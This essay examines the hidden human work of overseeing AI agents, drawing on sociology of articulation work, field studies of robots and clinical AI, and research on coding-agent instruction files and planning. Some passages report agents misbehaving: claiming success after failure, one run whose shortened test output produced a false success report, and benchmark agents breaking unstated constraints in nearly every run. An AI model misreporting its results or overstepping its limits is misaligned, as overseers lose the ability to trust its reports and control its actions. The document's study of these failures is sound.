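# The hidden human work of supervising AI agents

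## Human oversight and the idea of articulation work

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, with tools such as files, browsers and code. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a bug can search the code, edit several files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. It may work for hours before a person sees any of this.

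Organisations that use agents often require a person to approve, check or correct the agent's work somewhere in that sequence. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Human oversight is the wider term for supervising an AI system so that someone notices its failures and deals with them.

People supervise AI agents partly to catch errors. An agent can misread an instruction or report success after failing, and someone who knows the job may notice before this does damage. Supervisors also authorise actions such as payments, deletions and publications, which can be hard to undo and which an organisation may not want an agent to take without approval. A person is also needed to answer for what the agent does, because a customer or a court will want to hold somebody responsible and an agent cannot fill that role. Some laws require human oversight.

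These purposes have different requirements. Catching errors takes time and knowledge of the work, authorising takes the power to refuse, and being answerable, in the thinnest sense, takes only a name on a form. An organisation can therefore have someone to blame but no one able to catch an error or refuse an action, and the arrangement looks the same from outside. Such oversight is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but the overseer lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. A clerk with ten seconds per case is a nominal overseer, however conscientious, and so is a manager who can see that an agent's plan is bad but cannot stop it. Carelessness is a different failure, in which a reviewer has enough time, training and authority but approves everything without checking.

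### Articulation work

Supervising an AI agent is an odd job, because the agent produces what the employer wanted while the person explains, waits, reads and fixes. Sociologists called this kind of effort "articulation work" long before there were AI agents. Anselm Strauss, an American sociologist, developed the idea while studying hospitals with Shizuko Fagerhaugh, Barbara Suczek and Carolyn Wiener, his co-authors on the 1985 book *Social Organization of Medical Work*. "Articulation" here refers to joints, as in an articulated lorry, rather than to clear speech.

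In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) defined articulation work in general terms as putting together tasks and sequences of tasks, and aligning larger pieces such as subprojects, so that the main work keeps flowing. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) contrast it with production work, which for the computer scientists they interviewed meant running experiments and analysing data. Articulation work was the planning, coordinating, monitoring and adjusting around that. They also repeat the gloss "work to make work work".

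One of Strauss's hospital examples shows how much articulation work a simple task can require. After some operations, patients are at risk of lung infections, which nurses try to prevent by getting them to breathe deeply and cough up phlegm. Coughing hurts after surgery, so the nurse has to time the exercise around the patient's pain and painkillers. The nurse also has to explain the exercise before the operation, because afterwards the patient may be too heavily medicated to understand it. If the nurse was busy and forgot, the patient may refuse to cooperate. Then a respiratory therapist may have to come with a machine, and the therapist's visits have to fit around the nurse's pain rounds, which are running late because of another patient. If an infection still develops, the doctor revises the treatment and somebody has to win back the patient's trust.

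Strauss counts supervising delegated tasks among four processes that keep a project going, along with securing resources, dividing the labour, and matching people's motives to tasks. Delegation almost always leaves the person doing the task some discretion, so somebody else keeps the authority to monitor and assess the work and, if necessary, correct it. The human in the loop has much the same job, though Strauss was writing about people supervising people. He held that everyone on a project has some responsibility, formal or informal, for fitting the work together. An agent can do some of this, for instance by asking a question or writing a progress note, but nobody can hold it accountable for the parts it misses, and those fall to the supervisor.

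Strauss's work suggests that the size of the supervisor's share depends on the task. Drawing on the sociologist Elihu Gerson, he lists what makes factory production easy to organise: uniform products, clear goals, known steps, few decisions and unambiguous standards for judging the result. Hospital care meets few of these conditions. The jobs people give to agents vary in the same way. Converting a thousand files from one format to another is close to factory production, while finding out why customers are leaving is far from it. Fahimi and colleagues take a similar point from Joan Fujimura's fieldwork in cancer research, that spare resources and a clear division of labour make articulation easier, while uncertainty adds to it.

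Strauss also cites the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's study of a large AI research programme. Researchers would separate out a problem, work on it alone, and then have to fit the result back into the main project. This could become difficult when people had a lot of discretion and the coordination was tacit and scattered among them. Someone who gives an agent a loosely described job and gets back forty changed files faces a similar difficulty.

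Some people coordinate as their official job, which Strauss calls explicit articulation work. Others, such as secretaries on research projects, do much of it implicitly. When the work is routine, even the people involved may not notice it. If a standard hip replacement goes to plan, neither staff nor patient complains about coordination. It seems to happen by itself, and the staff may be unable to say how. It becomes visible only when something disrupts it, and then only for a time. This is a problem for oversight, because a supervisor who prevents an agent's mistakes early leaves very little for anyone else to see.

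By the early 1990s the idea had reached computing through computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the field that studies how people work together through technology. Researchers in the field were still debating its purpose. In *Taking CSCW Seriously* (1992), Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon proposed that CSCW should study what kinds of support cooperative work needs, rejecting the common view that the field was about computer support for groups. They used articulation work to show the problems this change of focus would bring into view. Research on small groups had paid little attention to these problems, yet the success of large systems in everyday workplaces would depend on them. A newsletter summary of the paper draws the practical lesson that designers can support articulation work but cannot replace it, despite what advertisements for project-management software promise.

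That lesson needs some care when applied to agents, because Schmidt and Bannon were writing about the systems of 1992. A present-day agent can do a fair amount of coordinating, such as splitting a job into parts, tracking what is left and passing pieces to other agents. Their argument still gives reason to expect some coordination that agents don't do, and to ask who does it.

### How work becomes invisible

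Invisible work is work that an organisation needs but that is missing from its official accounts, either because nobody sees it or because it does not count as work. The classic treatment is *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999), which starts from the claim that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators that count vary with the setting. Star and Strauss give the example of elderly nuns, some of them bedridden, who say prayers that people outside the convent have requested. Inside the convent this is valued work, and a shorter waiting list shows that the nuns are doing it, but in another setting they might seem idle.

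They then describe several ways that work or workers become invisible. An employer can treat the worker as a "non-person", a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Judith Rollins, a sociologist who worked as a maid for her research, found that one employer and her son talked in front of her as if they were alone. Employers of maids noticed the cleaning, and often supervised it closely, but overlooked the woman doing it.

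Conversely, everybody in a hospital can see the nurses, but their work goes unnoticed as part of the care people generally expect. "I am not a bed," one nurse told researchers. Hospitals routinely threw nursing records away once the patient had gone home.

Other work is invisible because it happens backstage. A concert audience does not hear the hours of practice, and a published scientific result leaves out most of the trial and error behind it.

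The last way that work becomes invisible, according to Star and Strauss, is through measurement. Managers reduce a workplace to numbers and use them to allocate money without seeing the work themselves, so both the work and the people can disappear from view. Star and Strauss cite Yrjö and Ritva Engeström's study of cleaners in Finnish companies. The standard for a clean building was based on visible dirt and a fixed cleaning schedule, and it worked poorly once people began to worry about bacteria, air quality and allergies.

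Human oversight of agents goes unseen mainly because it is treated as background work and because measurements leave it out. A programmer reading an agent's output is in plain view at a desk, but a count of completed tasks does not include that reading.

Following the social critic Ivan Illich, Star and Strauss also tell designers of computer systems that technical help moves work rather than eliminating it. The work sometimes goes to the machine and just as often to other people. Star and Strauss imagine a publishing system that spares scientists in distant laboratories duplicated effort and delay but disrupts technicians' reporting schedules and gives secretaries more data to enter. Later researchers use the word "patchwork" for the human labour that fills the gap between what people say an AI system does and what it actually does.

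Star and Strauss are wary of the obvious remedy, which is to record everything. Their main case is a group of nurses at the University of Iowa who tried to name and list everything nurses do, so that it would appear in medical records and count as professional work. The first version of their classification had about 336 entries. But greater visibility can bring more paperwork and closer surveillance. A sufficiently detailed description of a job can also become a prescription for it, leaving experienced nurses less room for judgement about, for example, what to say to a dying patient. According to *Classifying Nursing Work*, the Iowa group responded by naming each "intervention" but leaving the activities inside it unspecified. Star and Strauss add that some work stays hidden for good reasons, including discretion and the private workarounds that people develop at their own desks.

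The same trade-off applies to people who supervise agents, and monitoring them would be easy. Software that logs each request for approval can also log how many seconds the person took to answer. A manager could use that log to show that reviewers need more time, or to set them a quota.

Qin and Cheon (2026) argue in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that CSCW's workplace studies were "horizontal": they examined coordination among workers and neglected the vertical relation between workers and the owners of the business, which decides who gains from the effort. They exempt the Scandinavian projects of the 1970s and 1980s in which trade unions helped design systems. The criticism fits Strauss's 1988 model fairly well, since the model includes coercion and manipulation as ways of aligning people's work but says little about who profits. It fits the 1999 article much less well, because that article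 discusses maids, slavery and the power to define what work is at length. *Mechanisms of Invisibility* (2017) addresses pay more directly, arguing that cultural, legal and spatial mechanisms each obscure the fact that someone is working and so help lower the work's economic value. An employer who pays a fixed salary and does not count the hours spent correcting an agent gets those hours free, at least on paper.

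### The work of overseeing an agent

Overseeing an agent involves five kinds of work: contextualising, approving, checking, repairing and handing over. For example, the finance officer of a small charity might ask an agent to match a month's invoices against the bank statement and pay whatever is due.

- Contextualising is giving an agent the facts, limits and local knowledge it lacks, and fitting its output to the situation. The officer explains that one supplier has changed banks and that the trustees are disputing a roofing bill.
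- Approving is deciding whether the agent may take an action. Before each payment the agent stops and displays an approval prompt, a request for permission, and the officer accepts or refuses.
- Checking is finding out whether the output, and the way the agent reached it, are acceptable. She compares totals, opens some of the invoices and perhaps reads the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, its use of tools and its stated reasons.
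- Repair is correcting, redoing or working around what the agent got wrong. One invoice arrived both by post and by email and the agent paid it twice, so she rings the supplier to ask for the money back.
- Handing over is passing the work to the next person along with what that person needs to know. She leaves the auditor a note about the double payment and the roofing bill.

In practice these tasks overlap. Approving a payment carefully, for example, includes checking it. Doing less of one task also tends to create more of another. If the officer never mentions the roofing bill, she will later have to refuse the payment or recover the money. The only production work in this example is paying the invoices, which the agent did.

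The phrase "hidden labour behind AI" usually refers to other workers, those who label training data, rate a model's answers or screen out violent and abusive material, often for contractors and often for piece rates. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the name "ghost work" for such jobs. Ghost workers are paid to help make or maintain the model, whereas the finance officer works for an organisation that uses the finished product and supervises it on top of the job she already had. The two groups are also overlooked in different ways. Customers use the results of ghost work without thinking of the person who did it, as with Rollins's maids. The officer's colleagues see her every day but don't notice the supervising she does.

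It is easier to measure how much work supervision takes than to find out whether supervision gradually becomes nominal when an organisation does not recognise that work. A reviewer who receives more output than anyone could read will check it badly even if the employer logs and pays for every minute, so bad checking does not by itself show that a lack of recognition caused it. To show that, a study would have to compare people who face the same volume of output but differ in whether their employer counts the checking as work.

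## What field studies of earlier automation found

A few researchers have observed people supervising earlier automation, such as cleaning robots, self-checkout machines and medical alarms. Many of these studies are ethnographies, in which a researcher spends months at a site, observing the work and talking to the people who do it. This method is good for finding tasks that appear in no job description but poor for measuring how many hours they take, and the studies contain very few figures on that.

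### Robots at an airport and a recycling plant

For *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed frontline workers during the COVID-19 pandemic at an American airport with floor-cleaning robots and an American recycling plant where robots pick valuable plastics out of the rubbish. Workers at both sites continually calibrated, troubleshot and repaired the machines, and Fox and colleagues coined the term "patchwork" for this labour.

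They distinguish three forms of patchwork, which Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) summarise in *Pseudo-Automation*, a later study of shop cashiers. Compensating patchwork is doing the machine's job when it fails. Observation patchwork is watching for failures, or "babysitting the robots". Collaborative patchwork is making the machine and its surroundings fit each other, often by changing the surroundings.

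Sorters at the recycling plant spent much of the day on compensating patchwork. According to *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* (Moody College of Communication, 2023), an account of the fieldwork, a sorter had to stand beside the robots at nearly all times to collect the plastics they dropped or missed. When an arm jammed, the sorters did its work by hand to keep the line running. They also did observation patchwork. They had worked out a routine, not mentioned in any training manual, of checking the two robots every ten minutes.

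*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes an example of collaborative patchwork, drawn from 20 months of fieldwork at an airport that included workshops with sixteen cleaners. A manufacturer had supplied four robots for free in exchange for using the airport as a test site. The robots followed a mapped route, scrubbing the floor and disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. A robot could halt, jerk back and forth or spill water if travellers walked too close or a new sign was in the way. Some staff found that the robot could get around the building without these breakdowns if they took off the scrubbers and emptied the water tank, but it then disinfected the floor without cleaning it.

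When a robot did spill, a cleaner had to leave her own route and mop up before somebody slipped. One cleaner complained over morning coffee that the robots added "ten more minutes" to her routine, but this was a casual remark, not a measurement. The pandemic also makes it hard to isolate the robots' share of the extra work. The cleaning contractor had furloughed all but about ten of its 79 cleaners and was rehiring slowly. Each cleaner had taken on two or three extra tasks, some because of the robots and some because of missing colleagues.

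The cleaners were responsible for the robots but had little control over them. Only one or two shift managers had received dedicated training, so a cleaner who found a robot with a problem had to radio for help. Even the best-trained manager, whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, circled five of the fourteen items on his maintenance checklist because nobody had taught him to do them. He rarely met the manufacturer's technician, who usually visited on his days off, so he parked each faulty robot in a storage closet with a spare scrubber on top of the part that needed attention. If the scrubber had moved when he came back, he knew somebody had looked at the fault.

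People further from the floor saw the robots differently. Administrators said the robots augmented the night shift's cleaning. They insisted on running them by day, when the airport was busy and the robots worked worst, partly to show passengers that it was safe to travel. The technician thought the main difficulty was getting people used to the equipment. At the recycling plant, executives visited once a month and admired the machines. The sorters, nearly all Latina women, told the researchers that they were proud of their work, but their pay had not changed when the robots added to their work.

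One of the researchers who developed the term "patchwork" argues in Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) that the technology's problems persist, although designers usually present patchwork as temporary. Cleaners at the airport were still reporting halts and spills every day nearly two years into the pilot, a long time for early problems to last. Kang and Fox left while the pilot was still running, so they cannot show that the patches were permanent.

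When workers make up for a machine's fault, their workaround can last because it hides the problem. From across the hall, a robot with no scrubbers and an empty tank appears to be doing its job. A recycling line still delivers the plastic it should when a woman catches what the robot drops. In both cases, the worker compensates for the fault before it affects anyone with the money or authority to fix it, so a manager who looks only at the results has little reason to suspect a problem.

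### Repairing relations between people

When Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, workers had to repair working relations between nurses and doctors, not a machine. Sepsis Watch, built by a team there, is a deep-learning system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. Elish and Watkins studied its introduction in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society.

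Royer (2020) describes the routine in a summary of the report. The system processed each new patient's health record and flagged high-risk patients in an app. A rapid response nurse, who monitored the app but did not see the patients, then contacted the doctor in charge. The doctor decided whether to begin treatment, and the app tracked any treatment that followed.

The nurses were now calling doctors about a possible diagnosis, which reversed the usual hierarchy, and they had not examined the patients themselves. Many emergency doctors did not see sepsis as a priority for their department and felt that the alerts intruded on their judgement. The system could indicate that a patient was at risk but not why. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors questioned an alert, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based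 on an algorithm."

The nurses got around this by using what they knew of the team's schedules, gauging doctors' moods by asking how they were, and drawing on their clinical expertise, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". The nurses were mostly repairing the working relationships and habits that the machine had disrupted, so the term covers more than correcting a machine's output.

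Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Elish and Watkins wondered how much of the improvement was due to the nurses, whose calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds whether or not the alerts were any good. An ethnography cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of the software, but a trial could, by having nurses make similar calls about patients chosen without the model. Otherwise, the software may get credit for what the calls achieved, and a hospital that bought it without the nurses might not see the improvement it expected.

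In *AI in Context*, Mateescu and Elish (2019) examined grocery stores and small family-owned farms. Store staff had to guide confused customers through self-checkout and step in when new technology in the aisles failed. Farmers who adopted crop-management software or "smart" tractors had to put resources into making their crop data legible to the machines before they could get the promised benefits. The farmers' work is the closest in these studies to contextualising an agent, because they supply local facts that the system lacks. Mateescu and Elish prefer to say that organisations "integrate" such systems rather than "deploy" them, since "deploy" suggests that the product arrives ready to use.

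Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers who had worked with self-checkout. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum called "retailhell". They worried that these people might be unusually hostile to the machines, so they recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful difference in what the two groups said.

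They call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because the machine passes the cashier's task to an unpaid, untrained customer instead of taking it over. Cashiers then have to deal with several customers at once and spend more of their time on problems, including suspected theft. The ordinary checkout lanes also become more demanding, because customers with easy purchases have gone to the machines. This would happen even if the machines worked perfectly. Any system that takes the easy cases leaves people with harder ones on average, so an employer who expects the old pace is expecting more work.

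Watching for theft sets cashiers against customers whom they are also supposed to please. Moradi and colleagues found two main ways of coping, which they call relational patchwork. One is scapegoating, where the cashier blames the machine so that the customer does not feel accused. The other is hyperservicing, where she is so helpful that the customer has little reason to stay angry. Unlike most patchwork, scapegoating draws attention to the machine's faults, and perhaps exaggerates them. But it hides the cashier's own work in avoiding conflict, which would not appear in any sales record.

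Most self-checkout machines do not use AI, so the study is not direct evidence about AI. But it shows that people have to smooth over problems even when the unreliable part of the system is another person.

### Judging a machine's conclusion

Radiologists have a different problem with AI, because it gives them an opinion. For *Invisible Labor of Argumentation*, S.G. and Lyytinen (2026) spent 16 months in a radiology department that used 17 FDA-approved AI models. Some models sorted incoming scans by urgency, some supported a diagnosis and some offered a second opinion.

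S.G. and Lyytinen analyse the models' outputs with a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, a warrant that explains why the evidence supports the claim, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would fail. When a model marks a spot on a lung scan as suspicious, the mark is a claim. It often comes without a warrant or rebuttals, so the radiologist has to provide them. S.G. and Lyytinen call this effort "argumentation labor" and divide it into reconstructive, comparative, adjudicative and integrative forms.

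In the lung scan example, reconstructive labour would be working out what could have led the model to mark that spot, such as its shape or density. Comparative labour would be comparing the model's reading with the radiologist's own, and perhaps with an older scan. Adjudicative labour would be deciding which reading should stand if the two conflict. Integrative labour would be working the result into the diagnosis and explaining it to the doctor who ordered the scan. A radiologist might do all of this in a minute for an obvious false alarm, or spend far longer on a doubtful one.

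S.G. and Lyytinen call argumentation labour the "cognitive successor to articulation work". "Successor" seems too strong, because Strauss already counted monitoring and assessing delegated work as part of articulation, and a radiology department still has to schedule scans and pass on results. But the radiologists' case does add to the studies of robots, since a radiologist has to do a good part of the diagnosis to tell that a mark is wrong, while a cleaner can see a puddle without reasoning about it.

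In *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) studied two automatic detection tools in radiology and point out that evaluators generally compare the machine's performance with a human's. These comparisons ignore the social, tacit and emotional sides of interpreting an image. A tool could score well on them and still take up much of a radiologist's day with marks she has to consider and reject.

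### Who bears the load

In all these workplaces, the system needed more human help than its promoters had suggested, and whoever was nearest provided it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public space, draws on the same idea that workers make up the difference between seamless automation and fragile machines. Employers mostly added this work to existing jobs. The airport cleaners asked for one person whose only job would be to look after the robots, which would have made the work visible on a payroll.

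Fox and colleagues observed that patchwork often falls to the people whose tasks the machine is meant to perform. This is true of the sorters, cleaners and cashiers, but less so of the nurses, because Sepsis Watch gave them a new task instead of taking over an old one. Like the others, though, the nurses rank below the people who chose the system.

Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, argue that an occupation's low status helps cause AI tools to fail there. They reviewed research on AI in American social work, home healthcare and school teaching, three occupations in which most workers are women. In their account, managers and developers underestimate the skill a job takes, so they build and evaluate tools badly. Workers often cannot refuse to use the tools and may be blamed when the tools disappoint. For example, AI developers and school districts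 have attributed the shortcomings of classroom software to teachers' incompetence. This blame makes workers look less skilled, so managers and developers underestimate the job even more when they build the next tool.

The argument is plausible, but all three occupations have low status, so the review cannot show that higher-status workers fare better. The radiologists provide a partial comparison. They are well paid and highly respected, yet they too make up for what the machine lacks, and S.G. and Lyytinen found that they carry a disproportionate share of the liability. Low status therefore does not create the extra work, but it seems to affect what workers can do about it. Mateescu and Elish note that farmers may have more say than retail staff over whether to adopt a system, and the airport cleaners could not get training.

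Status also affects whose account reaches the public. Before the recycling fieldwork, Samantha Shorey and Estefania Rodriguez examined 50 news articles about automation in the recycling industry, published over five years. All of them quoted people such as chief executives, designers and facility managers, and none included a worker's perspective. In *Discarded Labor*, Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar pattern in press photographs of cleaning and recycling, which tended to show machines and the decision-makers who championed them.

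The researchers were biased in the other direction. Most of them went looking for overlooked labour, and a site where a machine ran for years without trouble would have made a less interesting study. They also didn't compare the hours workers spent on patchwork with the hours the machines saved. Their work is good evidence that this labour exists and takes skill, but it doesn't show that the labour cancels out the benefits of automation, or how common the worst cases are.

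### From fixed tasks to agents

Most of these systems did one kind of task. The airport robots cleaned floors, and the radiology models looked for particular findings in particular kinds of image. Galsgaard and Buch's *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, a study of two Danish hospitals, calls such systems "narrow-task" AI. The same AI agent may fix a software bug and draft a contract, so some of the lessons from these studies need adjusting for agents.

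The sorters spent eight hours a day beside the same two robots doing the same job, and came to know the robots' quirks better than an outsider would expect. A person who gives an agent a new kind of task each day has much less repetition to learn its weaknesses from. Knowing that the agent handles spreadsheets badly does little to help them guess how it will handle a contract.

The airport robots' failures were also easy to notice, since anyone could see a robot stopped in the baggage hall or a spill on the floor. An agent that has failed can still produce a tidy file and a confident summary, and in that respect its supervisor is more like the radiologist than the cleaner.

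A user can tell an agent about an unusual supplier, whereas nobody could tell an airport robot that a new sign was in its way. Agents can also often notice an error and try again. These abilities may remove some of the patchwork that rigid machines required, but they also make patchwork harder to define. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of generative AI in an organisation, contrasts workarounds in rigid systems with those in "malleable" ones. Earlier research often treated a workaround as a departure from the intended design, whereas generative AI models are unfinished by design and their users complete them. It is difficult to distinguish patching from normal use if nobody has specified what a system should do unaided.

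On several occasions a robot at the airport left its usual route, and in one case it ran into a concession stand. The shift managers believed these incidents followed software updates that the manufacturer had installed remotely without explaining them. Antoni wanted to know only how the robots' behaviour might change, not the technical details. People who rely on AI agents can face the same problem, because the supplier can replace the underlying model, and habits of checking that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

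Public administrators already do patchwork for systems that handle language. Roosevelt Forward describes government workers who take over from chatbots when members of the public get frustrated, and who catch mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits. Like the sorters, they deal with the machine's failures. But neither group had to write new instructions for the machine before each job or approve its actions one at a time while it worked. This research has few precedents for those parts of supervising an agent, and most of the evidence on them comes from programmers who use coding agents.

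## Preparing and steering an agent

Much of the work of supervising a coding agent comes before the agent starts a task. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and sorted the developers' oversight work into four forms. A priori control is setting an agent's instructions and limits before giving it a task. Co-planning is working out the goal and approach with the agent before it starts. Real-time monitoring is watching the agent run and stepping in, and post hoc review is examining and correcting its output.

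The three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Developers at other firms were reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run, also partly shaped the four forms. Most of the developers were experienced programmers who used agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues reason that what these developers find hard will be harder for everyone else. That is plausible for problems caused by inexperience, but less so for problems caused by heavy use, such as having a lot of output to read.

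### Instructions and limits

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write a plain-text instruction file for it to load each time, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file typically lists the main folders, the commands that build and test the software, and rules for the agent. One developer called this file "the most important asset" and said he was "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating" it.

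Another developer kept a deny list, a setting that blocks particular actions, and updated it with things the agent must never delete. Others banned certain code libraries. People based these limits on failures they had met or could imagine, so the limits do little to prevent failures nobody has thought of.

Some developers did much less. One had seen videos about configuring agents but stuck with the default settings. Another used an agent that a different team had set up and did not think he could choose the model. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, which Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute partly to the developers' reliance on one-off prompts instead of standing instructions.

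Studies of open-source projects partly support the claims of constant upkeep. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The typical gap between changes was about a day for two of the tools and three days for the third. Developers mostly added a few dozen words at a time and deleted very little, so the files tend to grow. In a sample of 332 files, about three-quarters covered testing and only 14.8% covered security.

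Many other files are rarely edited. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that 40.4% of the files they analysed had only one recorded modification. But their records came from pull requests that agents had submitted, so they may miss edits that people made directly.

Different agents also read different instruction files, so a team that uses several agents may have to keep several files consistent. Among the more popular projects with instruction files, 42.2% had them in more than one format. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, a location-history app, one file requires the program Prettier to check JavaScript formatting, and the other requires a rival program, Biome.

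Instruction files are fairly accurate about where things are. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,602 files against the code and estimated that 2.2% of their references to folders and files were wrong, a slightly lower rate than in the same projects' introductions for human readers. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. The existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such a rule often describes the design a team would like to have. A colleague could ask about the contradiction, but an agent may act on the rule without asking.

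When a line in the instruction file goes out of date, the agent is unlikely to fix it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had two models fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in all. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. An agent that used it ran no tests, and because the agent had also shortened the output, the computer reported success. With this line, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about two more steps per run than with the corrected version, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra effort from the other two lines, and the agents fixed nearly every bug regardless. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so a person has to do it, and someone who sees that the bug is fixed has little reason to check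 the file for outdated lines.

It isn't clear that all this upkeep is worth the effort. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that instruction files made four coding agents take more steps and cost more to run, while developer-written files raised the success rate only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. The agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, and more knowledge of the project would not have helped. But both studies measured whether agents solved the task, which is little evidence of whether the files work as limits, because an agent can edit a folder it was supposed to leave alone and still pass every test.

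### Planning with the agent

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely to itself. It would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. He and others therefore settled the main decisions first. They drafted a plan with the agent, asked it to justify its choices ("why do you think we need two classes?") and revised the plan until satisfied. They expected this to take less effort than changing the code afterwards.

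The developers also split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. A small piece is easier to review because it changes fewer files, and it leaves the agent fewer decisions to make without knowing the rest of the application. If the agent still missed the point, one developer would "bite the bullet" and write the central lines himself, leaving the agent to fill in the rest, so his supervision included some of the production work.

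In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found similar habits a year later. They watched 19 developers work on their own projects and then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. They compared what they saw with an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands. A coding agent can act on ordinary language, so the plan is already the command. As one participant put it, "the planning itself was the teaching." This saves a step, but the developer may also lose a chance to notice that the plan is vague.

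Some developers looked for the gaps by having the agent interview them about a feature until it had no more questions. Others had two models write competing plans or criticise each other's. Many plans included non-goals, things the agent should not do even if they seem helpful. One developer wrote a "change contract" before each task, listing the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour and the things the agent must not touch.

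Careful planning is meant to reduce the need to watch and correct the agent. Some Reddit users said that with a good plan their agents could run for days, or finish in a single pass. But these users chose to post about their methods, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether planning saved more time than it took.

### How much to specify

Planning is hard partly because much of what an agent needs to know seems too obvious to mention. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent wrote code that always stopped at T, but he wanted a setting for how long to stop there. Experienced programmers also follow requirements they seldom spell out, such as keeping code secure and easy to maintain. An agent is, in Ghimire and Damian's phrase, "a newcomer at the start of every session", so it lacks the unwritten knowledge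 of a project that a new colleague picks up over weeks of reading and asking questions.

To supply this knowledge, a developer has to notice that they have it and then guess which parts the agent lacks. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they could not know in advance how much guidance a task would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved. Some tended to give too much. One would tell the agent to write in Python even when that seemed obvious to her. Another developer found it hard to turn scattered requirements into a coherent account in the roughly 15 seconds he spent writing a prompt.

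The effect of a missing detail depends on the kind of detail. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, then versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were vague or absent. They ran every version with five models and four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its information. The table shows the average results for the complete tasks and for those with one kind of information missing.

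| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Unstated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that lacks a goal or context usually fails to finish, and its supervisor will probably notice. If the agent is missing only the constraints, it finishes as often as usual but breaks them almost every time. This result is partly due to the design of the test, which gave agents tools that would break the rules and withheld the rules themselves, though a cautious employee might have guessed that some files were private. Still, a supervisor who forgets to mention a restriction can get a finished task with no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

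The agents could ask for clarification but seldom did. When instructions were incomplete, they asked in roughly one in ten runs with three of the harnesses and in about one in four with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those requests would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. They advise people to first state what the agent may do and which data it may use.

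People who use agents for research have the same difficulty. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They selected the conversations in which a researcher reworded the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, such as a time period, the correct technical term or the kind of comparison the researcher wanted. This shows people discovering what they needed to say by reading an answer that didn't suit them. It is not a failure rate, because the selection leaves out questions that worked the first time.

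Wen and colleagues then removed such details from standard test questions. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, but their reports answered the original questions less well, so someone who checked only the citations would have missed the problem. The agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training instead of asking.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) expresses the choice of how much to specify as a sum of costs:

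$$C = S + G + V + R + I$$

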